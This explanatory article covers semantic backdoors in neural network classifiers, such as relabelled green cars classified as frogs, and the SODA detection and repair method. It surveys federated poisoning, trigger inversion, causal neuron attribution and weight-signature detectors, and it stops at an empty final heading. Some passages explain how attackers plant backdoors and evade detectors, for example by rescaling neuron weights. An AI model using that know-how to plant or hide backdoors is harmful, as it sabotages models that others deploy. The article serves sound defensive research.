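# Finding and Removing Semantic Backdoors by Reweighting Hidden Neurons

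## What is a semantic backdoor, and why do common defences miss it?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden fault that an attacker plants during training. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, it gives the answer the attacker chose. In most research the trigger is an artificial mark, such as a small white square in the corner of a photograph. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a natural feature that some unedited inputs already have. The usual example is an image classifier that recognises cars well but labels green cars as frogs.

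In *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called SODA. It inspects the hidden neurons of a trained image classifier to determine whether the classifier contains a semantic backdoor. If it does, SODA retrains a small part of the network to remove the backdoor. The method is meant for the common situation where someone gets a model from a third party, had no say in its training, and wants to know whether it is safe to use.

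### The parts of an image classifier

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron is a number that the network computes from the numbers in the layer before it. In a dense layer, the network computes a weighted sum plus a constant, Wx + b, where x is the incoming numbers, W the weights and b the constant. It then applies a nonlinear function, called an activation function, to the result. The most popular one, ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero.

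The first layer holds the pixels of the image, and the last holds one number per class, called the class score or logit. The layers in between are hidden. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. If "car" scores 5, "frog" scores 2 and the other classes score far below that, the probabilities are about 95 per cent for car and 5 per cent for frog.

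Training sets the network's weights. The network processes a batch of labelled images, and a loss function measures how far its probabilities are from the labels. The training program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and goes on to the next batch. This method, called gradient descent, doesn't check whether the labels are correct. If a picture of a green car is labelled "frog", each step on that picture moves the weights towards classifying it as a frog. An attack that adds or relabels training examples for this purpose is called data poisoning.

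The victim class is the true class of the inputs that the backdoor misclassifies (cars), and the target class is the class the model assigns them to (frogs). The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions of the two measures researchers report. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and the attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that it assigns to the target class. An attacker wants both to be high.

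### Patches, objects and natural features

The classic backdoor trigger is a patch added to an image. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues reproduced this attack on a handwritten-digit classifier. They stamped a white 4-by-4-pixel square on the bottom right corner of some training images and changed the labels of those images to the target class. The poisoned model classified 99.9 per cent of stamped images as the target class and 98.54 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 98.88 per cent for a model without the backdoor. To use this backdoor, the attacker has to stamp the same square on an image before the model receives it.

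With a physical trigger, the attacker changes the scene rather than the digital image. For example, a face-recognition model might identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as one particular person, but someone still has to put the glasses on.

A semantic trigger is a feature that already occurs in natural inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything to them. For example, a backdoored model classifies a passing green car as a frog, though the car's owner knows nothing about the attack. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) explains the difference using the set X of natural inputs and the set B of inputs that carry the trigger. For patches and physical triggers, B lies outside X because the attacker has to make those inputs, whereas for a semantic backdoor, B is a subset of X.

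B has to be a small part of X for the backdoored model to look accurate. The model gives correct labels on X outside B but the attacker's label on B, so it labels a green car "frog" when the correct label is "car". Every member of B that appears in a normal test therefore counts as an error. This is why semantic backdoors use rare features. If an attacker made the model label all red cars as frogs, it would be noticeably bad at classifying cars.

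### Thirty green cars

The idea comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their private data, and a central server averages the results. The attacker in the study controls one or a few participants.

For the image experiments they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. They chose three unusual features that the collection already contained: green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21 images) and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes (12 images). The target class was "bird"; the SODA experiments later used "frog". They held back three images of each kind for testing and trained the attacker's copy on the rest, which left only nine photographs of cars with striped walls. Each training batch of 64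 images contained 20 with the trigger, and the rest were ordinary images with correct labels, so that the network learned to tell the two apart. The attacker then multiplied its contribution by 100 so that it would survive the averaging.

A single poisoned contribution raised the joint model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100 per cent without reducing its accuracy on the ordinary task. The backdoor accuracy then declined slowly as honest participants continued training. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the honest participants' own pictures, so honest training overwrites that backdoor sooner.

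The 1,000 images used to measure the success rate were rotated and cropped versions of the three photographs held back. The result shows that the model learned more than the exact training images, but it is weaker evidence about green cars in general.

The backdoor barely changes accuracy because it affects so few images. The 30 green cars make up 0.06 per cent of the 50,000 training images. If they are equally rare in a test set of 10,000, there are about six of them, and a model that gets all six wrong loses 0.06 percentage points, which is too little to notice. Sun and colleagues, who planted the green-car backdoor through ordinary rather than federated training, found a larger gap. One of their CIFAR-10 networks reached 85 per cent accuracy with the backdoor and 88 per cent without it. Six cars cannot account for three points, so either the relabelled images did some harm elsewhere or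 the two training runs happened to come out differently. On traffic signs the gap was at most one point. A buyer who has only the poisoned model cannot measure such a gap, because they have no clean version to compare it with.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also explain why an attacker might want a trigger that needs no editing at test time. Suppose an attacker wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign but has no access to the images from the cars' cameras. To fool an unmodified model, the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. With a semantic backdoor, every car that runs the model misclassifies the advertisement without any change to the billboards.

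### What SODA takes a semantic backdoor to be

Sun and colleagues describe a backdoor attack by three things: a target label t, a key k, and a procedure G that produces attack inputs from the key. The attack works if the model assigns those inputs to t with high probability. Such an attack is semantic when it meets two further conditions:

- The key is a natural feature of the inputs, such as "green car" or "digit 8 on a blue background".
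- The procedure G does not modify any input.

Because G may not modify anything, it can only select. The attacker picks a rare feature, finds the training images that have it, changes their labels to the target class, and lets training run as usual.

This attacker is weaker than the one in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' federated study. She can change the labels of some training data but has no direct access to the model, and Sun and colleagues do not assume she knows its architecture or training algorithm. The federated attacker controls the whole training process on the devices he has taken over and can edit the weights by hand.

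The defender has the finished model, including its architecture and weights, but could not interfere with its training and doesn't know what the trigger is. The defender also has a small set of clean, correctly labelled data. In the SODA experiments this set is 5 per cent as large as the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. At a rate of 30 in 50,000, a random sample of that size contains one or two green cars, and possibly no examples of a rarer feature. Sun and colleagues therefore do not require the clean data to contain the trigger, and the defender probably has no example of it.

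The defender has to decide whether a backdoor exists, identify the target class and the victim class (assumed to be the only one), and produce a repaired model with a low attack success rate and nearly the old accuracy. The idea is that neurons that respond to "green" and neurons that respond to "wheels" together raise the score for "frog" when they should raise the score for "car". If that is right, the backdoor should show in how the neurons contribute to the classes, even when the defender tests only ordinary cars.

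### Other uses of the term

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) mentions the green car example but defines semantic backdoors more broadly. The attacker adds natural images of a kind unrelated to the task to the original training set, all labelled as one existing class. For CIFAR-10, the added images came from a randomly chosen group of related classes in CIFAR-100, a sister collection with other categories. If the chosen CIFAR-10 class were "ship", for example, it would then contain both ships and the unrelated images.

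The images are natural and unedited, so the result fits the general idea of a semantic backdoor. But unlike a green car, which is a car that the model misclassifies, an object from outside the ten classes has no correct label among them, so there is no victim class. A defence that looks for a victim class and a target class can find at most the target here, which matters for interpreting Berta and colleagues' later test of SODA.

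They also count combinations of objects as semantic backdoors. In the composite attack, which Lin and colleagues introduced, two particular objects cause the fault when they appear in the same image, although each alone is harmless. Sun and colleagues exclude this attack. They accept that its trigger consists of existing features, but their definition rules out manipulating training images, which the attacker has to do to build the combinations.

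In the third use, the trigger is edited into the image. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, return to federated learning and use a generative image editor to make changes such as adding black sunglasses to a person. Training on the edited faces with the attacker's label makes a hair-colour classifier misclassify people in sunglasses. For stop signs, the trigger is a small blue cap symbol above the sign. Herath and colleagues call these triggers semantic because they look plausible and follow the shape and shading of the scene. In the older vocabulary they are physical triggers with digitally made training examples, since the sunglasses could be real but someone has to put them on. The boundary is now loose enough that Abbasi and colleagues' survey lists glasses as an example of a semantic trigger and also discusses sunglasses among the patches.

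A detector's success on one kind of semantic trigger doesn't show that it will work on the others. Sunglasses cover roughly the same region of every face, so a detector can search for a compact pattern. The paint of a car varies in outline and position between photographs, and objects from an unrelated class may have no single visual feature in common.

### What trigger inversion looks for

The best-known way to check a model for backdoors is trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to find the pattern that activates the backdoor. Neural Cleanse was the first prominent method of this kind. Wang and colleagues reason that a patch backdoor creates a shortcut. Getting a clean model to classify an arbitrary image as "7" requires changing many pixels. If changing only a 16-pixel square in the corner is enough, that suggests a backdoor.

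The method treats each class in turn as a possible target. It searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, where the mask sets for every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the pattern replaces the original. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the search minimises

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images, where f(x′) is the model's prediction and t the class under examination. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to t. The second is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how much size counts. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern forces more than 99 per cent of the clean images into the class. What comes out is, approximately, the smallest patch that turns everything into a "7", then the smallest that turns everything into an "8", and so on.

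The program then looks for masks of unusual size. It gives each mask an anomaly index, which is the distance between the mask's size and the median size, divided by the typical distance from the median. If the median size is 60 and the typical distance is 10, a mask of size 12 has an index of 4.8. Masks with an index above 2 count as outliers, but the program treats only the unusually small ones as suspicious.

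This works well for patches. On the handwritten digits, the planted square had size 16, and the search recovered a mask of size 12 in the same corner. For a face-recognition model with a planted square of 576 pixels, it found a pattern of about 171 pixels that had the same effect. All six poisoned models in the study had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2.

For the green-car model, the same procedure searches for one pattern, in one fixed place, that makes the model classify ships, dogs and aeroplanes as frogs. Green paint alone would not do this, because the backdoor needs a car as well as the colour. The pattern would have to paint a whole green car over each picture, which may well take as many pixels as painting a frog. There is therefore no reason to expect the mask for "frog" to be smaller than the mask for any other class.

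Restricting the search to pictures of cars removes part of the difficulty. Berta and colleagues ran K-Arm, a later inversion method, in this way over all pairs of classes. But K-Arm too reports a backdoor only when the pattern it finds is small, and a car's colour can cover much of an image. If a car fills a third of a CIFAR-10 image, recolouring it changes about 340 of the 1,024 pixels. A single mask that works for every photograph has to cover more, because the cars are in different positions. Sun and colleagues note more generally that natural features have no bound on their size. Both groups found that inversion methods did poorly on semantic backdoors.

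Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a pattern that causes unexpected behaviour if and only if someone adds a trigger to the input, so it would be unfair to call this a malfunction. If an attacker teaches a model a wrong label, for instance that a photograph of Obama shows Bill Gates, they classify it as ordinary poisoning and "not a backdoor attack". Relabelling green cars is much closer to that case than to adding a white square. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that mask size is an unreliable clue even for patch backdoors. They trained a model with a patch backdoor while also training it to resist the small patterns that Neural Cleanse finds. The recovered mask was larger than that of a clean model, and accuracy on the main task fell by only 0.9 per cent.

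Other common defences have related problems. Some filter inputs while the model is in use, looking for images that keep their label under disturbances that would change the label of a normal image. Images with a planted pattern behave this way, but a photograph of a green car is a normal image with no planted pattern to detect. Certification methods prove that small changes to an input cannot change the model's answer. A semantic backdoor works without any change to the input, so this guarantee, though valid, does not protect against it. SentiNet cuts out the region of an image that mattered most for the decision and pastes it onto other images to see whether they all take on the same label. For a green car, that region is plausibly much of the car, and pasting the main object of one photograph over another can also change the answer of a model that has no backdoor.

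### Planted fault or accidental shortcut?

Even without an attacker, neural networks can learn rules that look much like semantic backdoors. If most green things in a training set are frogs, a network may treat green as evidence for "frog" and misclassify a green car as a frog.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the structure of the data, backdoor triggers are indistinguishable from features the data already contain. In one demonstration, an attacker uses hats as the trigger in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, so that adding a hat pushes the model's prediction towards "cat". The altered images look like ordinary photographs of hats, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag them. The paper also gives the example of a tennis ball, a naturally occurring feature that already sways the model's predictions strongly enough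 for an adversary to exploit without planting anything. By most definitions, using it would count as a backdoor attack.

Similar findings exist for patches. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes natural backdoors, which are fixed alterations that make a normally trained model misclassify images a person would still classify correctly. It compares a planted patch covering 4.6 per cent of the image with a similar small patch that works on a model nobody has attacked. According to Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence*, natural backdoors can arise when a strong pattern in harmless training data goes together with one label. They trace planted and natural backdoors to the same mechanism, an overly linear response in some neurons, and designed a training procedure against both. It lowered the attack success rate about 55-fold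 for planted backdoors but only 1.75-fold for natural ones, so a shared mechanism does not guarantee that one remedy works equally well on both. Natural backdoors may be more entangled with features the model needs, but this is a guess, and the experiment concerned patches.

The overlap is larger still for semantic backdoors, because the trigger is a natural feature in both cases. Berta and colleagues had to account for what they call "unintended" semantic backdoors in their experiments. Before planting a backdoor, they checked which outside category a clean model was most likely to assign to the target class, and excluded that category as the closest thing to a natural backdoor. Their clean models then assigned the remaining trigger images to the target class only at chance level.

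The same check applies to the standard example. Frogs are often green, so a clean CIFAR-10 classifier might already mistake a few green cars for frogs, and the attack's success rate should be compared with that baseline. Sun and colleagues' list of models gives the success rate for clean networks as "not applicable". The rate in the poisoned model is 100 per cent, so a baseline is unlikely to overturn the result, but it would show how much of the error the attack introduced.

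The training data offers the clearest evidence of whether a backdoor was planted or arose by accident. In SODA's threat model, the attacker mislabels training images, so anyone with access to the training set can find cars labelled "frog". Such labels don't prove malice, since careless annotators also make mistakes. Sun and colleagues assume that the defender has only the trained network. The defender may be able to find neurons that push the network towards classifying cars as "frog", which may be enough to repair it, but would need the training data to accuse the supplier of sabotage.

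## How is a hidden neuron's causal contribution to a class measured?

To find the neurons that make the network more likely to classify cars as frogs, SODA changes one hidden neuron at a time and measures how much each class score changes. Sun and colleagues call this amount the neuron's causal attribution to the class. The idea comes from causal inference, the study of how to distinguish a variable's effects from things that are only correlated with it. Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, discuss other ways to correct faulty networks with causal inference.

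### Observing and intervening

A structural causal model consists of variables and rules, and each rule computes one variable from its direct causes. The model is written M(X, U, f, P), where X is the set of variables that the rules compute, U is the set of variables determined outside the model, f is the set of rules, and P is the probability distribution over U.

*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SODA's forerunner CARE, illustrates this with the example of a medicine. A patient's age affects both whether they take the medicine and how likely they are to recover. A variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome is called a confounder, and it can make a useless medicine look effective.

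Suppose the medicine does nothing. Young patients recover 90 per cent of the time and old patients 50 per cent of the time. Of the people who take the medicine, 80 per cent are young, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. Someone who only observes the patients then sees 82 per cent of the takers recover and 58 per cent of the others, a gap of 24 points.

An intervention removes the confusion. It replaces the rule for one variable with a chosen value and leaves every other rule alone. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, do(medicine = 1) means giving the medicine to everyone, whatever their age. Under do(medicine = 1) and do(medicine = 0) the recovery rate is the same, so the causal effect is zero. For a variable x with two values, the average causal effect on an outcome y is

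E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

where E stands for the average.

### A network as a causal model

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Network Attributions* that any feed-forward network has this form. Each neuron is a variable, its direct causes are the neurons in the layer before it, and its rule is the weighted sum followed by the activation function. The outside influences are whatever produced the pixels, such as the scene and the lighting. They can make neighbouring pixels similar even though no pixel causes another. For CARE, Sun and colleagues extended the argument to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, because their neurons are also functions of the previous layer.

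Causal analysis is unusually easy in a neural network because a defender with the finished model has every rule that determines its output, and can run the same photograph twice, once with a neuron altered and once without. A doctor, by comparison, doesn't know the rules that govern recovery and can't both treat and not treat the same patient.

Correlation can still mislead someone who only observes neurons without changing their values. For example, one neuron might respond to grass and another to green skin, with both active in most frog pictures. If only the skin neuron has a non-zero weight to "frog", the frog score will usually be high when the grass neuron is active, but changing the grass neuron's value won't change the score.

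Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a real instance of this in a small recurrent network they trained on artificial sequences whose first three values determined the class. Integrated Gradients, a common method for measuring how much each input matters, assigned importance to all three values, while their intervention-based measure assigned none to the third. To check which was right, they replaced each value in turn with random noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first value changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. The network had never learned to use the third value, and they attribute the gradient method's mistake to strong correlations between the inputs.

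### SODA's formula

For a hidden neuron x and a class c with class score y_c, Sun and colleagues define the causal attribution as

CA = | E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(x = x′)] |, with x′ = ax + b

The first average is the class score on clean images with the network unchanged. The second is the class score on the same images after the intervention, which multiplies the neuron's value by a and adds b. The vertical bars discard the sign, so a fall of 2 counts as much as a rise of 2. By definition, a and b must be non-zero. In the experiments both are 1, so the intervention adds 1 to the neuron's value.

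The computation goes as follows:

1. Run a set of clean images through the network and record the average score for each class.
2. Choose one neuron in the last dense layer. For each image, add 1 to that neuron's value and recompute all the class scores.
3. Average the new scores for each class and take the distance from the old averages.
4. Restore the neuron and repeat with the next one.

Suppose two images of cars have frog scores of −1.0 and 0.4, which average −0.3. After the intervention, the scores are 0.2 and 1.6, which average 0.9, so the neuron's attribution to "frog" is 1.2. If the intervention also lowers the average car score from 5.5 to 4.7, the neuron's attribution to "car" is 0.8.

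SODA does this separately for the clean images of each class, here called the source class. This gives one number for every combination of neuron, source class and predicted class. With 512 neurons in the layer and ten classes, there are 51,200 numbers.

### Why the intervention adds something

The defender probably has no example of the trigger, so a neuron that responds only to the trigger may have zero activation on every available image. The offset b is meant to make such a neuron detectable.

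A "green" neuron might be 0 on all the clean images and have a weight of 3 to "frog", while an "eyes" neuron might average 2 on those images and have a weight of 1 to "frog". The table gives the size of the change in the average frog score under three interventions.

| Intervention | "Green" neuron | "Eyes" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the neuron (set it to 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Double its value | 0 | 2 |
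| Add 1 to its value | 3 | 1 |

Deleting or doubling a value of 0 changes nothing, so those tests show no contribution from the green neuron to the frog score. Adding 1 simulates the neuron being active and reveals the strong connection. Sun and colleagues' conference slides likewise describe causal attribution as the effect of the neuron "being activated".

The offset of 1 is arbitrary, and its effect depends on the neuron's scale. Adding 1 is an enormous change for a neuron that normally ranges from 0 to 0.2, but a trivial one for a neuron that ranges from 0 to 50. If someone multiplies all the weights and the constant going into a ReLU neuron by 10 and divides the weights coming out of it by 10, every prediction stays the same, but the neuron's attribution falls to a tenth. This rescaling doesn't affect the deletion test, because the neuron's average value rises by the same factor as its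 outgoing weights fall. SODA uses the offset despite this drawback because it needs to detect silent neurons. An attacker who can only relabel training images cannot directly rescale neurons, but one who can edit the weights could do so in seconds.

### Measures that try many values

Earlier causal measures set the neuron to many different values instead of changing it once. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who were interested in input neurons, define the attribution of a value α as

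E[y | do(x = α)] − baseline

where the baseline is the average of E[y | do(x = α)] over the whole range of values that x can take. A positive result means that setting x to α raises the output above its usual level under intervention, and a negative result means that it lowers it.

This gives a curve for each neuron. In a network that identifies three species of iris, for example, small petal widths favoured the first species, moderate widths the second and large widths the third. A single upward step in petal width would describe the second species badly, because it raises that species' score for flowers with narrow petals and lowers it for flowers with wide ones. SODA averages such changes before discarding the sign, so they can cancel out and leave an attribution near zero.

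The curve takes a lot of computation. The simplest method holds the neuron at α, runs all the data through the network and averages the output, and repeats this for each α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced the full runs with an approximation based on the averages and covariances of the inputs, which cut one computation on a digit classifier from 3.04 seconds to 0.04. They then fitted a polynomial through the computed points to estimate the rest of the curve. The number of computations still grows with the number of neurons times the number of values tried.

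CARE uses E[y | do(x = β)] without a baseline, where y measures the network's misbehaviour. For a backdoor, y is the model's output for the target class, so the defender must already know the target class. Analysing a small network that classified people by income used 12,400 samples and took 120 seconds on a laptop-class processor. CARE then selects the top 10 per cent of neurons, 13 in that network, as candidates for repair.

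Sun and colleagues call their measure lightweight because it needs only one altered value per neuron and image. If another measure tries 20 values, SODA needs a twentieth of the computation. They also object that other measures often draw the trial values from the range the neuron takes on the sampled data. For the green neuron that range contains only 0, so every trial repeats the deletion test.

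### The attribution reduces to a weight

In the worked example above, adding 1 to the neuron raised the frog score by exactly 1.2 on both images. The increase is the same for every image whenever the neurons feed the class scores through a plain weighted sum. This has a consequence that Sun and colleagues do not state.

Write the score for class c as

y_c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + d

where x₁ to xₙ are the neurons' values, w₁ to wₙ their weights to class c, and d the constant for that class. Replacing one neuron's value x by ax + b changes the score by

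w(ax + b) − wx = w((a − 1)x + b)

With a = 1 the term containing x disappears, and with b = 1 only w remains. Every image's score changes by w, so the average does too, and the causal attribution is |w|, the size of the weight from the neuron to the class. The attribution would be the same for photographs of cars or frogs, or for random noise.

This holds under two conditions. The first is that no activation function comes between the altered value and the class score, which is normally true of the final dense layer of an image classifier. In the standard ResNet18, which Sun and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, the final layer computes the class scores directly from 512 values. If the neurons have their own ReLU, the program must add 1 after it. Adding 1 before the ReLU would make the result depend on the images and would often have no effect. For example, a neuron at −5 would move to −4, and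 the ReLU would turn both values into 0.

The second condition is that y_c is the class score, not the probability. With a car score of 5 and a frog score of 2, adding 3 to the frog score raises the frog probability from about 5 to 50 per cent. If the car score is 10, the same addition leaves the frog probability below 1 per cent. Sun and colleagues use the term "class activation values", and the values they list for one model range from −2.55 to 1.67, so they cannot be probabilities.

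Under these conditions, the many-valued measures add little. If a neuron's values range from 0 to 4 and its weight is 3, the attribution that Chattopadhyay and colleagues define is 3 × (α − 2), a straight line whose slope is the weight. SODA's single step therefore loses only the sign in the last layer. But with 512 neurons and ten classes, a program could get the same result without running the network, by reading the 5,120 weights from the model file and taking their absolute values.

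The 51,200 attributions are then ten copies of the same 5,120 numbers, one for each source class, so SODA's later averaging over source classes adds nothing. Computing the attributions also needs no clean data, though later steps do. When SODA compares how the neurons contribute to different classes, it compares rows of the output weight matrix, where each row holds the weights to one class. This comparison may well reveal a backdoor, but it tests only the stored weights, and the clean images don't affect the result.

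None of this applies to earlier layers. There, the effect of adding 1 depends on the image because of later activation functions, so the measure contains information that no single weight does.

### What the missing sign leaves out

The sign matters because of how training on mislabelled images changes the weights. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect for the last layer. For an image with the target label, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight leading to the target class is (p − 1) · x, where p is the probability the model gives that class and x is the neuron's value. Because p is below 1 and x is never negative after ReLU, the slope is negative whenever the neuron is active, so gradient descent raises the weight.

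For every other class, the slope is that class's probability times x, and the weight goes down. Suppose the model gives a green car labelled "frog" a 90 per cent probability of being a car and 10 per cent of being a frog, the green neuron's activation x is 2, and the step size is 0.01. The neuron's weight to "frog" rises by 0.018, and its weight to "car" falls by the same amount. After many such steps, the neuron may end up with a weight of 3 to "frog" and −3 to "car". Its attribution is 3 for both classes, which shows that it matters to both, but only the signed weights show that it moves images from "car" to "frog".

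Sun and colleagues' worked example differs from their published formula. It uses the average class score after the intervention as the attribution and does not mention subtracting the original average or taking the absolute value. A program written that way would record the original average plus w, which preserves the direction of the effect. The reduction to |w| follows from the published formula, so it applies to the experiments only to the extent that the program followed that formula.

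The absolute value causes a second difficulty. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so subtracting 2 from a neuron's weight to every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But if the neuron's weights were 3 to "frog" and 0 to "car", they become 1 and −2, and its larger attribution switches from "frog" to "car". Ordinary training rarely produces such a shift, because the changes that one image makes to a neuron's weights add up to zero across the classes, but someone editing the weights could introduce it.

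### Backdoor signatures in final-layer weights

If SODA's first step amounts to inspecting output weights, it belongs to an older line of work. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) looked for backdoors, also called trojans, in the weights of the final layer. They found that the weights to a backdoor's target class often had a clearly different distribution from the weights to other classes, with a higher average, and that such differences were rare in clean networks. Their test needs no images and very little computation.

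Yu and colleagues examined how reliable that signature is, using backdoored CIFAR-10 models with different architectures and triggers. The weights to the target class were clearly raised in some models but not in others, including some whose last hidden layer neatly separated poisoned images from clean ones. One ResNet18, for example, had average-looking weights but an unusually large constant d for the target class. SODA's intervention cannot detect such a change, because altering a neuron does not change the constant.

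Yu and colleagues therefore combined several statistics of the weights and constants in a detector called DFBScanner. On a collection with more than 5,000 backdoored models, it flagged 97.17 per cent of the backdoored models and 0.95 per cent of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a related method that feeds random numbers into the final layer in place of real neuron values and looks for a class that receives unusually high probabilities. Random values between 0 and 1 give each class an average score of half the sum of its weights, plus its constant, so the test takes into account both the constant and the signs of the weights.

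These successes may not carry over to a green-car backdoor. In the attacks that Yu and colleagues tested, the trigger works on images of every class, so it has to outweigh the evidence for all of them. A green-car backdoor only has to outweigh the evidence for "car", and it can use neurons that already respond to cars. Suppose a wheel neuron and a green neuron each add 2 to the frog score, and the car score is 3. A green car is then classified as a frog, while an ordinary car is still classified correctly. Changes this small can disappear in an average. Raising one weight by 3 in a row of 512 raises the row's average by less than 0.006. Comparing individual neurons, as SODA does, is more likely to detect the change.

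Results for other architectures are mixed. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) scores each class by how closely its output weights align with the weights of early layers. The true target class often scored high for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, but less often for SSBA, which gives each image its own faint pattern. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) found no signature in models that detect defects in programs, even when the poisoned training had changed only the final layer, where any trace of the backdoor had to be. Attacks on these models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, so a working backdoor doesn't always shift the distribution of the weights feeding its target class.

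### Do the selected neurons respond to the trigger?

Sun and colleagues tested their measure on 14 backdoored models in what they call a feasibility study. Unlike a real defender, they had images with the trigger and knew the target class. This let them identify the neurons that reacted to the trigger and then check whether causal attribution found those neurons using clean images alone.

They first ran images with the trigger through each model and noted the neurons with unusually high activity, using the same kind of outlier rule that Neural Cleanse applies to its masks. They then did the same with clean images. They called neurons that stood out only on images with the trigger "guilty" and those that stood out only on clean images "benign". Finally, they used clean images to compute every neuron's causal attribution to the target class and selected the outliers.

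On average, the selection contained 90.3 per cent of the guilty neurons and 26.7 per cent of the benign ones. Influence estimation, used for comparison, usually measures how much a result depends on one training example by leaving that example out. Here it left out a neuron instead. It selected 63.2 per cent of the guilty neurons and 76.4 per cent of the benign ones, so it was more likely to select a benign neuron than a guilty one.

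The algebra of the last layer explains much of this contrast. Leaving out a neuron changes the class score by its weight times its value, so the test tends to pick out neurons that are active on clean images, which is how Sun and colleagues defined the benign group. The effect of adding 1 does not depend on activity. If the attributions equal the sizes of the weights, the 90.3 per cent means that nearly all the neurons that stand out on trigger images in the trained networks also have unusually large weights to the target class. The training process described by Yu and colleagues should produce this pattern, which is the study's best evidence that semantic backdoors leave a trace in the output weights.

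The percentages are less useful for judging what share of the selected neurons are guilty, because Sun and colleagues do not give the sizes of the groups. If a model had 10 guilty neurons and 40 benign ones, the selection would contain about nine guilty and eleven benign. Some benign neurons may be selected for good reason. A neuron that responds to the shape of a frog should have a large weight to "frog", and retraining it could make the model worse at recognizing real frogs.

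Calling a neuron "guilty" also implies more than the study measured. The label is based on observation, not intervention: a neuron gets it for being active when the trigger is present. A neuron that responds to green paint but has no influence on the frog score would also get the label. A stricter test would reset each guilty neuron to its normal value on pictures of green cars and count how many of the pictures the model then classified as cars.

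## How do the contributions reveal the target class and the victim class?

To determine whether a model contains a semantic backdoor, SODA first searches the measured contributions for a class whose pattern differs from the others. If it finds one, it treats that class as the target and uses clean images to find the victim class. If no class stands out, SODA reports that the model has no semantic backdoor and stops.

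### Comparing one class with the rest

For each class, SODA lists every neuron's attribution to that class, which gives 512 numbers in a ResNet18. It then averages the lists of all the other classes, neuron by neuron, and computes the Pearson correlation between the class's own list and this average:

r = cov(V₁, V₂) / (σ₁σ₂)

V₁ is the class's own list and V₂ is the averaged one. Their covariance, cov, is positive when the same neurons tend to have high values in both. The standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ measure how spread out the values in each list are. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 1 means that the neurons that matter most to this class also matter most to the others.

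A toy network with four neurons shows how a backdoor can lower the correlation, r. Suppose the neurons' average attributions to the other classes are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their attributions to "frog" are the same, so r is 1. If a backdoor raises the first neuron's attribution to "frog" from 1 to 4, r falls to 0.13. In a layer of 512 neurons, one such change would lower r far less, so a noticeable drop requires changes to many neurons or very large changes to a few.

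Adding the same amount to every attribution, or doubling them all, leaves r unchanged. SODA's test therefore misses a uniform rise in the target class's attributions, but it responds to changes in which neurons matter to a class. The test by Fields and colleagues instead checks for a higher average weight.

The program repeats the comparison for the clean images of each source class. The slides by Sun and colleagues show the results as a grid, with a row for each source class and a column for each predicted class. SODA averages each column, which gives ten correlations for a ten-class model.

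### How low is abnormally low?

The correlations vary even in a clean model, so SODA uses an anomaly index to identify suspicious ones. This index, which Neural Cleanse applies to mask sizes, divides each value's distance from the median by a typical distance. The typical distance is normally the median of all the distances (the median absolute deviation, or MAD) multiplied by 1.4826.

A more familiar rule flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean. Leys, Klein and colleagues (2013) advise against it because outliers distort both the mean and the standard deviation, which makes the outliers harder to find. Medians are much less sensitive to a few extreme values.

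Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 converts it into a standard deviation for values that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Half of such values lie within about 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, and 1.4826 is 1 divided by 0.6745 (Real Statistics, *Identifying Outliers using MAD*). An index of 2 then means that a value lies two standard deviations from the median.

Sun and colleagues define the MAD as the mean of the distances, although the name refers to the median. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the usual median version in its account of Neural Cleanse. An outlier's own distance increases the mean, so in a ten-class model, an index based on the mean and the constant 1.4826 cannot exceed 6.7, however extreme one class is.

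### The target class in a digit classifier

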